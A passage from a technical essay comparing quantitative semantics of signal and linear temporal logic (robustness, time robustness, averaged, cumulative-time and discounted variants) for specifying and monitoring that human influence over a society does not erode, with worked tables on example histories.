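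The standard *robustness* of a formula goes back to Fainekos and Pappas (2009), *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, which uses metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. A formula divides all possible signals into two sets, those that satisfy it and those that violate it. The distance between two signals is the largest gap between them at any moment. A signal's robustness is its distance from the set it does not belong to, positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it.

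That distance is hard to compute directly, so Fainekos and Pappas approximate it with a recursive rule. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, restated the rule for STL. Writing ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ in round t, it is:

| Formula | Robustness in round t |
|---|---|
| f ≥ 0 | the value of f in round t |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
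| φ or ψ | max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| always[a,b] φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t') for t' from t + a to t + b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t') for t' from t + a to t + b |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | the maximum, over the same t', of min(ρ(ψ, t'), the minimum of ρ(φ) in rounds t to t' − 1) |

The minimum stands for "all" because a single negative value makes it negative, just as one false case makes a universal statement false. The maximum stands for "some" because one positive value is enough to make it positive.

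The formula "h ≥ 0.8 until[0,2] h ≤ 0.6" is an example of "until". On the three-round signal 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, its first predicate has margins 0.1, −0.3 and −0.1, and its second has margins −0.3, 0.1 and −0.1.

- If "until" ends in round 0, no earlier round matters and the value is −0.3.
- If it ends in round 1, the value is min(0.1, 0.1) = 0.1.
- If it ends in round 2, the value is min(−0.1, 0.1, −0.3) = −0.3.

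The maximum of these is 0.1, so the formula holds with a margin of 0.1.

The rule is *sound*, meaning that positive robustness guarantees that the trace satisfies the formula and negative robustness guarantees that it does not. In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) used the proof assistant Isabelle to check a proof that a smoothed version of the rule is sound. If the robustness is r, the verdict stays the same under any disturbance that changes each predicate's margin by less than |r| in every round. For the floor, errors of less than |r| in measuring h therefore do not change the verdict, which is useful if h comes from measures as uncertain as those proposed for human influence.

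A robustness of 0 does not settle whether a history satisfies a formula. The step limit of 0.01 has robustness 0 on steady erosion because the first step is a drop of exactly 0.01. That history satisfies the formula, but one with a slightly larger first drop would violate it.

The recursive rule can also understate the true distance. For example, no disturbance can make "always (h ≥ 0.4 or h ≤ 0.6)" false, but on a signal that stays at 0.5 the rule gives a margin of only 0.1, because each predicate has a margin of 0.1. Fainekos and Pappas show that the rule does not understate the distance when a trace satisfies a formula built only from predicates, "and" and "always". A floor is such a formula, so its positive margins are exact.

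### How one round decides the value

For the floor "always[0,99] h ≥ 0.3", robustness is the lowest value of h in the first hundred rounds, minus 0.3. The next table also gives robustness over longer windows. For the unlimited window, the greatest lower bound of h replaces the minimum, and this bound is 0 for steady erosion.

| Rounds covered | Steady erosion | Brief lapse | Late loss | Constant partial influence |
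|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | +0.07 | −0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| 0 to 199 | −0.16 | −0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| 0 to 299 | −0.25 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| All | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

Over the first hundred rounds, late loss scores best because its loss has not started yet, and no formula restricted to those rounds could detect it. The brief lapse ranks below steady erosion in every finite window, although influence is full in all but one of its rounds. This is because robustness here depends only on how far influence falls. If the lapse lasted from round 50 to round 99, its robustness would still be −0.3.

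With an unbounded time window, the brief lapse, steady erosion and late loss all get −0.3, so the margin distinguishes them no better than the yes-or-no verdict does. Fainekos and Pappas warn that a signal decaying towards zero never satisfies "eventually the signal is at or below zero", and they recommend bounded time windows for this reason. Steady erosion likewise never satisfies "eventually h ≤ 0", and its robustness for that formula is 0, which is inconclusive.

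Roboticists call the underlying problem *masking*. In *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control*, Ahmad (2026) compares two robots that must stay at least 1 unit from an obstacle. One stays 1.01 units away the whole time, while the other usually stays 5 units away but drops to 1.01 once. Both have a robustness of 0.01. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* that the standard semantics also fails to distinguish a single glitch from repeated violations.

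"Eventually" has the same defect in reverse. Donzé and Maler point out that a short spike scores as well as a lasting rise to the same height. A formula that requires influence to recover eventually would therefore score one good round as highly as a permanent recovery to the same level.

For some purposes, the worst round is the right one to measure. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) uses the example of a robot that must stay within range of a Wi-Fi router. If the robot strays, its robustness depends on the farthest point it reaches, which also shows how much more range the router would have needed. For human influence, the minimum makes sense if a single round without influence is enough for something irreversible to happen, but less sense if the harm builds up over time. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time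 Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that the minimum and maximum remain the most common choice in testing and monitoring. Other variants of STL average or accumulate instead.

A different formula can also change the ranking without changing the semantics. Under "always[0,99] eventually[0,10] h ≥ 0.5", influence that falls below 0.5 must recover within ten rounds. The brief lapse now scores +0.5, constant partial influence +0.1, and steady erosion −0.13. This order matches the intuition that a short interruption matters less than a lasting decline. However, the formula allows any number of short interruptions, so a history that alternates between full influence and none would also score +0.5, although people have no influence in half of its rounds.

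### Rates of decline

An STL predicate depends only on signal values at a single moment, so plain STL cannot compare h with its earlier value. Donzé and Maler note this limitation and mention a time-shift operator as a remedy. In a model with rounds, a history variable d is enough. It equals the value of h in the previous round minus its value in the current one, with d = 0 in round 0. The step limit is then "always d ≤ 0.01", and robustness applies to it as usual.

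The scores for rounds 0 to 99 are discouraging, with −0.99 for the brief lapse, 0 for steady erosion, and +0.01 for both constant partial influence and late loss. Under steady erosion, the margin in individual rounds also improves, from 0 in round 1 to about 0.006 in round 100, because the loss per round shrinks as influence does. The proportional version avoids this problem. If q is the share of influence lost since the previous round, "always q ≤ 0.005" has a margin of −0.005 in every round of steady erosion after round 0.

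Combining a floor with a step limit raises a problem of scale. The robustness of "h ≥ 0.3 and d ≤ 0.01" is the smaller of the two margins. For constant partial influence, the margins are 0.3 and 0.01, so the step limit alone determines the robustness, merely because steps are small numbers. Dividing each margin by its threshold would make them comparable, but whoever writes the specification has to justify that choice too.

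The two margins are more informative when read separately. In round 99 of steady erosion, h is 0.07 above the floor. If a step limit of 0.01 continues to hold, h cannot fall below the floor before round 106. It actually does so in round 120, because the steps have become smaller.

STL*, an extension of STL introduced in *On Expressing and Monitoring Oscillatory Dynamics* (2012) to describe oscillations, can compare values further apart in time. Its *freeze operator* stores the current value of a signal for later use. If h* is the stored value, the formula "always, freeze h as h*, then always[0,50] h ≥ h* − 0.2" forbids a loss of more than 0.2 within any 50 rounds. Without the 50-round window, the formula is equivalent to the earlier limit on m − h.

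Freeze operators can make monitoring slow. A straightforward monitor checks every stored value against every later round, so its work grows with the square of the trace's length, and each further nested freeze operator raises the power by one. *Fast Robust Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic with Value Freezing Operators (STL*)* (Ghorbel and Prabhu, 2024) presents shortcuts for typical traces. With two nested freeze operators and 10,000 data points, its monitor took about 3 minutes to give a yes-or-no verdict and about 17 minutes to compute a robustness value accurate to within 2%. A history variable such as m needs only one comparison per round, so it is preferable whenever a single stored number is enough.

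### Margins measured in time

Donzé and Maler also define a *time robustness*, which measures how far events could shift in time before the verdict changes. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2021) defines it for rounds. The time robustness of a predicate in round t is the number of further rounds for which its truth value stays the same, with a positive sign if the predicate is true and a negative sign if it is false. "Not", "and", "always" and the other operators follow the same rules as before. This forward-looking version measures tolerance to events that come earlier than expected, and a backward-looking version measures tolerance to delays.

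In steady erosion, "h ≥ 0.3" is true through round 119. From round 99 it stays true for 20 more rounds, and from any earlier round it stays true for longer. The time robustness of "always[0,99] h ≥ 0.3" is therefore +20, so the whole decline could come 20 rounds earlier without violating the formula.

| History | Rounds 0 to 99 | Rounds 0 to 299 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady erosion | +20 | −∞ |
| Brief lapse | 0 | 0 |
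| Late loss | +100 | −∞ |
| Constant partial influence | +∞ | +∞ |

Over 300 rounds, time robustness separates the brief lapse from the permanent losses, which ordinary robustness does not do well. The lapse scores 0 because it lasts only one round. A lapse of k rounds would score −(k − 1), so the score falls as an unbroken violation gets longer.

The infinite values depend on the histories running for ever. Recorded data end, so a method needs a rule for the rounds after the last one. The counting method of Rodionova and colleagues stops at the end of the record, so a predicate's count there is always 0. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead fills the missing rounds with the first or last recorded value. This is optimistic for a slow decline, because it treats influence as constant after the record ends. Someone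 watching steady erosion in round 99 would also need a forecast to know that the margin is 20 rounds, because the later rounds have not yet been recorded.

When a specification has several signals, they may also shift separately. People's votes on a committee might disappear earlier than expected, while their reliance on an AI adviser grows later. The forward-looking and backward-looking measures each cover shifts in only one direction, and *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) proposes a measure that covers both. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022) distinguishes shifts that move all signals together from shifts that move each by its own amount.

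Time robustness does not depend on how deep a loss is. It gives the same value to a permanent fall to 0.29 and a permanent fall to 0, because "h ≥ 0.3" is false in both cases. Donzé and Maler therefore combine the two kinds of margin by computing time robustness at several safety margins. For steady erosion over the first hundred rounds, the time margin is 20 rounds at the floor of 0.3, but only 5 rounds if h has to stay at least 0.05 above it.

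The minimum causes masking here too. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) points out that when a specification joins several parts with "and", a violation of one part can determine the time robustness whatever happens in the others. Time robustness also does not reflect how often violations recur. If influence alternates between 1 and 0 for ever, each violation lasts one round, so the time robustness of the floor is 0, the same as for a single lapse.

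## Averages and accumulated time within a window

For a floor, standard robustness is based only on the margin in the worst round. Several groups have replaced the minimum with an average, a sum or a count, so that more of the history affects the value. Their reasons were mostly practical. If one round determines the score, improving any other round doesn't raise it, so a program searching for a better controller has little to guide it.

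The two simplest summaries of rounds 0 to 99 already disagree about the test histories.

| History | Average of h | Rounds with h at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady erosion | 0.634 | 69 |
| Brief lapse | 0.99 | 99 |
| Late loss | 1 | 100 |
| Constant partial influence | 0.6 | 100 |

Late loss again gets the maximum score because the window ends before the loss occurs. Constant partial influence ranks last on the average, below steady erosion, but steady erosion ranks last on the count by a wide margin.

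### Averaging the margins

*Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2016) defines the value of "always[a,b] φ" as the plain mean of φ's values in the window. "Eventually" still takes the maximum. For each round where "φ until ψ" could end, the mean of φ up to that round is averaged with the value of ψ in that round, and the largest result is the value of the formula.

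This semantics was designed for controllers that repeatedly plan some steps ahead. A mean is a linear function of the signal, so if the system is linear and the specification has no "or", the planning problem is a convex quadratic program, which can be solved quickly. Planning with the minimum usually requires integer variables and takes much longer.

In one of Lindemann and Dimarogonas's experiments, a pump filled a leaking water tank whose level had to be at least 1 during two periods of 72 seconds, with a limit on the total amount of pumping. One plan maximised standard robustness, and the other maximised the average, with the required level as a separate constraint. The margins over the required periods added up to 5.12 for the averaging plan and 3.01 for the standard one. But the averaging plan let the level fall to exactly 1 at one moment, when an arbitrarily small disturbance would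 break the specification, whereas the standard plan could absorb any disturbance up to 0.215. They suggest standard robustness for safety-critical systems and averaging where the constraints are mostly soft.

The separate constraint is necessary because a positive average doesn't imply that the formula is true. For "always[0,99] h ≥ 0.3", the value is the average of h minus 0.3. The brief lapse violates the formula but still gets a value of +0.69.

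### Variants that separate good rounds from bad

The earliest of these variants is AvSTL, which Akazaki and Hasuo introduced in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (2015). They built it for falsification, the search for inputs that make a system violate its specification. AvSTL adds averaged versions of the temporal operators. The averaged "always" evaluates the ordinary "always" on every shorter window with the same starting point, then averages the results. In a model with rounds, it takes the lowest margin in rounds 0 to T for each T from 0 to 99, then averages these minimums.

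AvSTL also keeps positive and negative values separate. On the brief lapse, the lowest margin above 0.3 is 0.7 for the first 50 windows and −0.3 for the other 50, so the positive value is 0.35 and the negative value is −0.15. The averaged operators are true or false in the same cases as the ordinary ones, so the sign of a value no longer shows whether the formula holds. *Signal Convolution Logic* (Silvetti, Nenzi and colleagues, 2018) points out this defect.

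*Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2019) defines *cumulative robustness*, which adds margins up instead of averaging them. It also has a positive and a negative part. The positive part of "eventually[a,b] φ" is the sum of φ's positive values over the window, so a controller that maximises it reaches the required condition quickly and stays there. In the paper's example, a signal must lie between 1 and 3 at some point. Two signals both have a standard robustness of 1, but the one that stays in the range longer has a cumulative robustness of 7.5, and the other has 2.5.

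If the positive part is above zero, the formula is true, but no such theorem covers the negative part. Cumulative robustness still treats "always" as a minimum, so an influence floor has the same positive margin as before. "Eventually" uses the sum, so the formula "eventually[0,99] h ≥ 0.5" gives 15.5 for steady erosion, 49.5 for the brief lapse, 50 for late loss and 10 for constant partial influence.

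Rewriting "always φ" as "not eventually not φ" changes nothing in ordinary STL, but here the rewritten formula would add up φ's positive margins even if φ failed in some rounds. The brief lapse would then score +69.3 on a floor that it violates. Haghighi and colleagues avoid this by excluding formulas that negate "eventually".

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, keep the sign reliable by using different formulas for satisfaction and violation. They scale signals to lie between −1 and 1, and the value η of a predicate is half its margin. For "always φ" over N rounds:

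- If η is positive in every round, the value is the geometric mean of the N numbers 1 + η, minus 1.
- Otherwise, the value is the sum of the negative η, divided by N. Positive rounds contribute nothing.

The rule for "eventually" mirrors this one, and the rules for "and" and "or" also use means. Mehdipour and colleagues prove that a formula is true if its value is positive and false if its value is negative. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) extends the method to continuous time, because a robot can avoid an obstacle at every sampled moment and still hit it between samples.

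The next table compares four rules for the floor "always[0,99] h ≥ 0.3". The last row has smaller numbers partly because it halves the margins.

| Rule for "always" | Steady erosion | Brief lapse | Late loss | Constant partial influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | +0.07 | −0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Mean | +0.334 | +0.69 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| AvSTL, positive part | +0.334 | +0.35 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | +0.163 | −0.0015 | +0.35 | +0.15 |

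The arithmetic-geometric mean works best over a longer window. Over rounds 0 to 299, steady erosion scores −0.048, late loss −0.05 and the brief lapse −0.0005. All three violate the floor, but the lapse's score is about a hundred times closer to zero than the other two. Standard robustness ranked the lapse joint last.

The drawback is that the score jumps at the point of violation. Steady erosion scores +0.138 over rounds 0 to 119, but just below zero if the window includes round 120, where h first falls below 0.3. Lowering h by only 0.0025 in round 119 would also violate the floor, despite the score of +0.138. A perturbation much smaller than the score can therefore change the verdict here, contrary to Mehdipour and colleagues' description of a positive score as a margin within which no perturbation does so.

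### Early surpluses

A plain average lets high influence early on make up for low influence later. Steady erosion therefore has a higher average than constant partial influence over the first hundred rounds, even though influence has fallen to 0.37 by the end of them. Its average drops below the constant 0.6 only when the window contains at least 114 rounds. Late loss averages 0.667 over 300 rounds, although the last hundred have no human influence, and its average takes 334 rounds to fall below 0.6.

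Someone could defend this result because the people alive in the early rounds did have that influence, and an average counts it in full. But their surplus doesn't help the people in round 299 unless they used it to build lasting safeguards. If a surplus shouldn't make up for a later shortfall, the specification can cap h at 0.6 before averaging. Steady erosion then averages 0.539 over the first hundred rounds, while constant partial influence stays at 0.6.

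### Decline and recovery

An average also ignores the order of the rounds. Suppose steady erosion ran backwards, with h rising from 0.37 in round 0 to 1 in round 99, so that the society regains its influence over the window instead of losing it. The average is still 0.634, and 69 rounds are still at or above 0.5. Sums of margins and geometric means don't change either, because they depend only on which values occur and how often.

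AvSTL does depend on order, but it scores the decline higher than the recovery, which is the wrong way round for this purpose. Its averaged "always" gives a higher score to satisfaction that lasts from the start of the window, so for the floor of 0.3 the decline gets +0.334 and the recovery only +0.07.

With a shorter window, the formula "every run of 20 rounds has an average of at least 0.5" can distinguish scattered bad rounds from a cluster of them. It can't distinguish a decline from the recovery obtained by reversing it, because the reversal only changes the order of the runs. To do that, the specification has to compare earlier rounds with later ones, for example by storing averages in history variables. In the decline, h averages 0.79 over the first fifty rounds and 0.48 over the next fifty. A rule that forbids the average from falling by more than 0.1 from one block of fifty rounds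 to the next therefore rejects the decline and accepts the recovery.

### Weighting the rounds

Another remedy is to give later rounds more weight, which signal convolution logic (SCL) can do. Silvetti and colleagues designed SCL for requirements between "always" and "eventually", such as the requirement that the blood glucose of people with diabetes should not stay above 180 mg/dL for more than 3 hours a day.

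In the operator ⟨k, p⟩φ, the *kernel* k gives each moment in a window a positive weight, with the weights summing to 1, and p is a number between 0 and 1. The formula is true if the moments where φ holds have a total weight of at least p. If the weights are equal, p is the minimum fraction of the window during which φ must hold. The operator means "always" within the window when p = 1. Silvetti and colleagues suggest a rising kernel for glucose, because a high level is more dangerous shortly before the next meal.

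An example for influence uses p = 0.6 and the condition "h ≥ 0.5" over rounds 0 to 99. A rising kernel could give round t a weight proportional to t + 1.

| | Decline from 1 to 0.37 | Recovery from 0.37 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of good rounds, equal weights | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Weight of good rounds, rising weights | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Robustness, equal weights | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Robustness, rising weights | −0.04 | +0.20 |

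The robustness of ⟨k, p⟩φ is the highest level that φ's robustness meets or exceeds in rounds with a total weight of at least p. Silvetti and colleagues prove that the formula is true when this value is positive and false when it is negative, and that when it is positive, no smaller disturbance can make the formula false. SCL guarantees both properties, and none of the averaging rules does.

SCL has no "until" operator, and Silvetti and colleagues compare it only with the part of STL that has "always" and "eventually". Users must also choose the kernel themselves. A rising kernel gives the most weight to the end of the window, which makes sense if the window ends in the present and people care about where things are heading.

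### At least τ rounds

*Cumulative-Time STL*, or CT-STL, adds one operator to STL. The formula C[I, τ] φ is true if φ holds in at least τ of the rounds in the interval I. The operator can also express upper limits, because in a window of 100 rounds, for example, "h is below 0.5 in at most 20 rounds" means the same as "h is at least 0.5 in at least 80 rounds".

The introduction to the paper describes the operator's robustness as φ's maximum robustness in the interval. The formal definition instead uses the τ-th largest value, with τ rounded up to a whole number. In the paper's example, φ has the values 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, −1 and 4 in seven rounds, and τ is 4. The fourth-largest value is 3, although the paper prints 4. Any disturbance smaller than 3 leaves φ true in at least four rounds, but one slightly larger than 3 could leave it true in only three.

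For "h ≥ 0.5" over rounds 0 to 99, raising τ moves the robustness from that of "eventually" to that of "always".

| History | τ = 1 ("eventually") | τ = 50 | τ = 80 | τ = 100 ("always") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady erosion | +0.5 | +0.11 | −0.05 | −0.13 |
| Brief lapse | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Late loss | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Constant partial influence | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

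At τ = 80, steady erosion fails and the other three histories pass. The brief lapse fails only if the formula requires all hundred rounds.

Chen and colleagues prove that positive robustness implies truth and negative robustness implies falsity. They also state the converse, but it fails at the boundary because a signal that stays at exactly 0.5 satisfies the formula with a robustness of 0.

Like a plain average, the operator does not depend on the order of the rounds, and a single round still determines its value. With τ = 80, the twenty lowest rounds can all fall to zero without changing a positive score.

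### A tiered limit

Using several limits at once restores some sensitivity to depth. Chen and colleagues take their main example from IEEE Standard 1547-2018, which covers the connection of small generators, such as solar installations, to the electricity grid. The standard limits how long such a generator may push the voltage above certain levels within any minute, and it allows less time for higher levels.

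| Voltage, as a multiple of the normal peak | Total time allowed in any minute |
|---|---|
| Above 1.3 | 16 milliseconds |
| Above 1.4 | 3 milliseconds |
| Above 1.7 | 1.6 milliseconds |
| Above 2 | none |

In CT-STL, each row with a time allowance becomes one cumulative-time formula. The operator "and" joins these formulas to the absolute limit, and "always" applies the combined formula to every one-minute window.

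A limit on low influence could follow the same pattern. For example, suppose that in any 100 consecutive rounds, h may be below 0.5 in at most 20 rounds, below 0.3 in at most 5, and below 0.1 in at most 1. The next table shows the first round in which a history exceeds an allowance.

| History | Round | Limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Steady erosion | 89 | below 0.5 |
| Erosion of 0.4% per round | 193 | below 0.5 |
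| Erosion that levels off at 0.5 | never | |
| Brief lapse | never | |
| Late loss | 201 | below 0.1 |
| Constant partial influence | never | |
| Alternating between 1 and 0 | 3 | below 0.1 |

The tiers allow a single lapse but not repeated ones. They reject the alternating history, which satisfied the earlier formula requiring every dip to recover within ten rounds. They also detect steady erosion 31 rounds earlier than a floor of 0.3 does. Over the first hundred rounds, the robustness of the combined limit is +0.5 for both the brief lapse and late loss, +0.1 for constant partial influence and −0.05 for steady erosion. This ranking is probably closer to how most readers would judge those rounds than the ranking by average, which put constant partial influence last.

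Like floors, the tiers do not detect erosion that stops above the highest one. Adding a tier such as "below 0.7 in at most 50 rounds" would detect erosion that levels off at 0.5, but it would also reject constant partial influence. The electrical standard also has an absolute limit at the top, which would suit a society where a single round without influence could do irreversible harm.

### Does the operator add expressive power?

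Chen and colleagues claim that CT-STL can express requirements that STL cannot, and say they know of no other temporal logic that can express cumulative time. They contradict the second claim in their discussion of earlier work, where they acknowledge that SCL can express cumulative time with a suitable kernel.

The first claim also looks too strong. CT-STL works in rounds, and its definition doesn't exclude intervals that contain a single round, so "Eventually[7,7] φ" means that φ holds in round 7. Plain STL can therefore express that φ holds in at least two of rounds 0, 1 and 2 by listing the possibilities: φ holds in rounds 0 and 1, in rounds 0 and 2, or in rounds 1 and 2. The same method works for any finite window. The robustness is also the same as in CT-STL. Each pair's value is the smaller of its two margins, and the largest of these values is the second-largest of the three margins.

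In this setting, the operator adds brevity. Without it, the list for "at least 50 of 100 rounds" would have about 10²⁹ entries. Repeatedly splitting the window in half gives a much shorter formula, but one that is still impractical to write or check by hand. In continuous time, the translation fails because a window contains infinitely many moments.

### Monitoring as the rounds come in

A monitor has to report on a window before the window is complete. Chen and colleagues adapt a method from ordinary STL that computes, after each round, the lowest and highest robustness that any continuation could still produce. Each unseen round gets the full range of possible values, which for "h ≥ 0.5" is −0.5 to +0.5. The monitor then takes the τ-th largest lower bound and the τ-th largest upper bound.

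With τ = 80 and a window of rounds 0 to 99, the monitor's range for steady erosion after round 79 is −0.05 to +0.05, so the verdict is still undecided. After round 89, the upper bound is just below zero, because only 69 rounds have been good and even a complete recovery in the remaining ten would bring the total to only 79.

The algorithm uses two heaps to avoid sorting the whole window again after each round. A heap is a data structure that gives immediate access to its smallest or largest element. One heap holds the τ largest values in the window, so its smallest element is the answer, and the other holds the rest. When the window moves forward, the algorithm adds the new value, discards the old one once it reaches the top of a heap, and moves elements between the heaps to keep exactly τ in the first. The work per round grows logarithmically with the heap sizes.

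In the first case study, Chen and colleagues simulated a small electricity grid with short circuits and checked it against the IEEE limits. Each of the 100 simulations covered 60 seconds in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. In one run with two short circuits, the monitor established a violation after 72 milliseconds. In a run without a short circuit, it could confirm compliance only near the end of the minute, because the standard allows so little excess that a few moments of it could still have broken a limit. If a tiered limit on influence also had small allowances, a monitor would establish violations early but confirm compliance only late.

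For the full set of limits, the monitor ended 92 of the 100 simulations early. Total simulation time fell from 5,370 to 2,975 seconds, and monitoring took about 200 seconds. A simpler monitor that recomputed everything after each step took about 58,600 seconds.

The second study concerns an artificial pancreas, a device that measures blood glucose and delivers insulin. Over 24 hours, with a reading every five minutes, glucose had to be below 70 mg/dL for less than 4% of the time, above 180 mg/dL for less than 25%, and between these levels for at least 70%. In one simulated day, glucose was above 180 mg/dL for 170 minutes, then 130, then 80. Each episode was far shorter than the 360-minute limit, but together they lasted 380 minutes. The monitor detected the violation at about 20:55, during the third episode.

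For the three limits together, the monitor shortened the total running time of 100 simulations from 11.6 to 10.1 seconds, but the monitoring itself took 92 seconds. A device that a patient wears has no simulation to shorten, so the benefit there would be the early warning, which would have come about three hours before the end of the day.

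## Discounting near and distant losses

A window gives no weight to the rounds after it, which is why late loss could get the maximum score. Discounting covers the whole infinite history but multiplies what happens t rounds ahead by γ^t, where γ is again a discount factor. If γ is 0.99, the weight is 0.61 at round 50, 0.13 at round 200 and 0.00004 at round 1,000.

Discounting is common in economics and game theory. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar brought it to system verification in 2003 with *Discounting the future in systems theory*. They argued that in a system that never terminates, a potential bug in the distant future is less troubling than one today. Temporal logics now use discounting in two ways that are easy to confuse. One picks out the worst round after discounting and the other adds up all the discounted rounds, so they give very different results for a brief lapse.

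### The worst discounted round

*Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) extends linear temporal logic (LTL), the standard logic of "always", "eventually" and "until" for traces that move in rounds. In the extended logic, LTL^disc, every formula has a value from 0 to 1. A state predicate has the value 1 or 0, and the value of "not φ" is 1 minus the value of φ. A conjunction takes the minimum of its parts' values, and a disjunction takes the maximum. A signal between 0 and 1 can also serve as a basic formula, so h can be used without a threshold.

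The new operator is a discounted "until". It comes with a discounting function w, which assigns each round a number between 0 and 1, always falls, and tends to 0. Examples are γ^t and 1/(t + 1). If φ_t and ψ_t are the values of φ and ψ in round t, then

value of "φ until_w ψ" = maximum over t of min( w(t)ψ_t , minimum over j < t of w(j)φ_j ).

On an infinite trace, the least upper bound replaces the maximum. Discounted "eventually ψ" is short for "true until_w ψ". Since "true" has the value 1 and w falls, the terms for earlier rounds are never the smallest, which leaves the maximum of w(t)ψ_t. Discounted "always φ" is short for "not eventually_w not φ", so

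value of "always_w φ" = minimum over t of 1 − w(t)(1 − φ_t).

Each round's shortfall, 1 − φ_t, is discounted more the further away the round is, and the largest discounted shortfall determines the value. For a yes-or-no predicate that first fails in round i, the value is 1 − w(i). A violation in the far future therefore has only a small effect, as Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014) point out in *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*.

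With γ = 0.99, a total loss of influence in round 50 alone makes "always_w h" equal to 1 − 0.99^50 = 0.395. A permanent total loss from round 50 onward gives the same value, because later rounds have smaller weights and so cannot produce a larger discounted shortfall. The next table gives "always_w h" for the four test histories.

| History | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady erosion | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.284 |
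| Brief lapse | 0.923 | 0.395 | 0.049 |
| Late loss | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.181 |
| Constant partial influence | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The brief lapse scores below both permanent losses in every column. With γ = 0.99, steady erosion has its largest discounted shortfall in round 69, when h and the weight are both about one half. After that, the weight shrinks faster than the shortfall grows, so the rest of the decline doesn't affect the score. An erosion of 0.1% per round also ends with no influence, but it scores 0.965.

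Almagor and colleagues defend this dependence on a single round with the example of a disk error-correcting procedure that first adds errors and removes them only if it runs long enough, so stopping it early even once does lasting damage. As with the minimum in STL, this defence does not cover harm that builds up over many rounds.

### The discounted sum

The other mechanism computes

(1 − γ)(h_0 + γh_1 + γ²h_2 + …).

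The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average between 0 and 1. Its value is (1 − γ)/(1 − 0.99γ) for steady erosion, 1 − γ^n for a permanent total loss from round n, and 1 − (1 − γ)γ^50 for the brief lapse.

| History | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady erosion | 0.840 | 0.503 | 0.091 |
| Brief lapse | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Late loss | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.181 |
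| Constant partial influence | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Any permanent total loss has the value 1 − γ^n under both mechanisms, so they agree on late loss. They differ on a brief lapse, which barely lowers a sum.

The ranking depends on γ. At 0.95, late loss comes first and constant partial influence last. At 0.999, constant partial influence comes second, behind the brief lapse and far ahead of the two permanent losses. As γ rises, steady erosion drops below constant partial influence at 0.985, and late loss does at 0.995. Two people who agree on the facts about these histories can therefore rank them differently if one discounts by 1% a round and the other by 0.1%.

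*Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2003) combines both mechanisms in DCTL, an older logic for states with several possible futures. Its discounted "always" takes the value of the worst discounted round, its discounted "eventually" takes the value of the best, and a third operator computes the discounted average. "For all futures" takes the lowest value over the possible paths, and "for some future" takes the highest. In models with probabilities, DCTL uses expected values instead of the values of single paths.

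Probabilities also make "eventually" ambiguous. In an example by de Alfaro and colleagues, a quantity is 0.2 now and will be either 1 or 0 in the next round, with equal probability, and γ is 0.8. If we only observe the system, the best discounted value is 0.8 on one path and 0.2 on the other, for an average of 0.5. If someone has to choose between stopping now and continuing, they can have 0.2 for certain or an expected 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the value is 0.4. They compare the first case to the highest water level in a vessel and the second to deciding when to retire on a bonus that changes from year to year. People who could entrench their influence in a constitution only once would have to choose when to do it, as in the second case.

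Almagor and colleagues credit Eleni Mandrali with an earlier discounted version of LTL, which uses discounted sums. A later logic, *discounted duration calculus* (2016), adds discounting to a language for describing how long conditions last.

### Axioms for power over time

Heitzig and Potham derive their rule for aggregating over time from axioms. Their starting point is P, the aggregate power of all people in one round, measured in bits. They want a single number T for a whole history and require the following:

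- T depends only on the sequence of values of P. It does so continuously, and it rises whenever P rises in any round.
- If two histories have the same P in some round, that shared value does not affect which of them ranks higher.
- Adding a final round in which everyone has unlimited power changes nothing.
- Putting the same extra round in front of two histories does not change their order.
- Moving power to an earlier round raises T. This is the *impatience* axiom.
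- Multiplying all capabilities by the same factor below 1, which subtracts a constant from every P, does not change the order of histories.
- If a single person faces two unrelated one-step situations at once, T is the sum of its values for each.

Their Proposition 5 states that T must then have one of three forms, where λ is a positive scale factor that they set to 1:

1. T = λ × (sum over t of γ^t P_t)
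2. T = λ log₂ (sum over t of γ^t 2^(−ηP_t)), with η below 0
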